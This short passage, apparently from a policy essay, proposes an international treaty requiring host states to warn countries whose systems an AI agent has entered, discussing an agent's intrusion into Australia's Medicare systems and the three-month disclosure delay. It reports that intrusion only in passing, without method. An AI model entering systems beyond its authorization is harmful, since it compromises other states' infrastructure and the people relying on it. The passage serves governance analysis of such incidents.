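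A similar treaty for AI would require a host state to warn any country whose systems an agent had entered. Developers would have to report to their own government first, so each host state would need a law setting a short deadline for those reports. Such a treaty could have spared Australia most of the three-month wait after the Medicare intrusion. It could also have given Australia grounds for a claim against the United States if American officials had known about the intrusion and not disclosed it. It would not have prevented the intrusion or made OpenAI pay for it.
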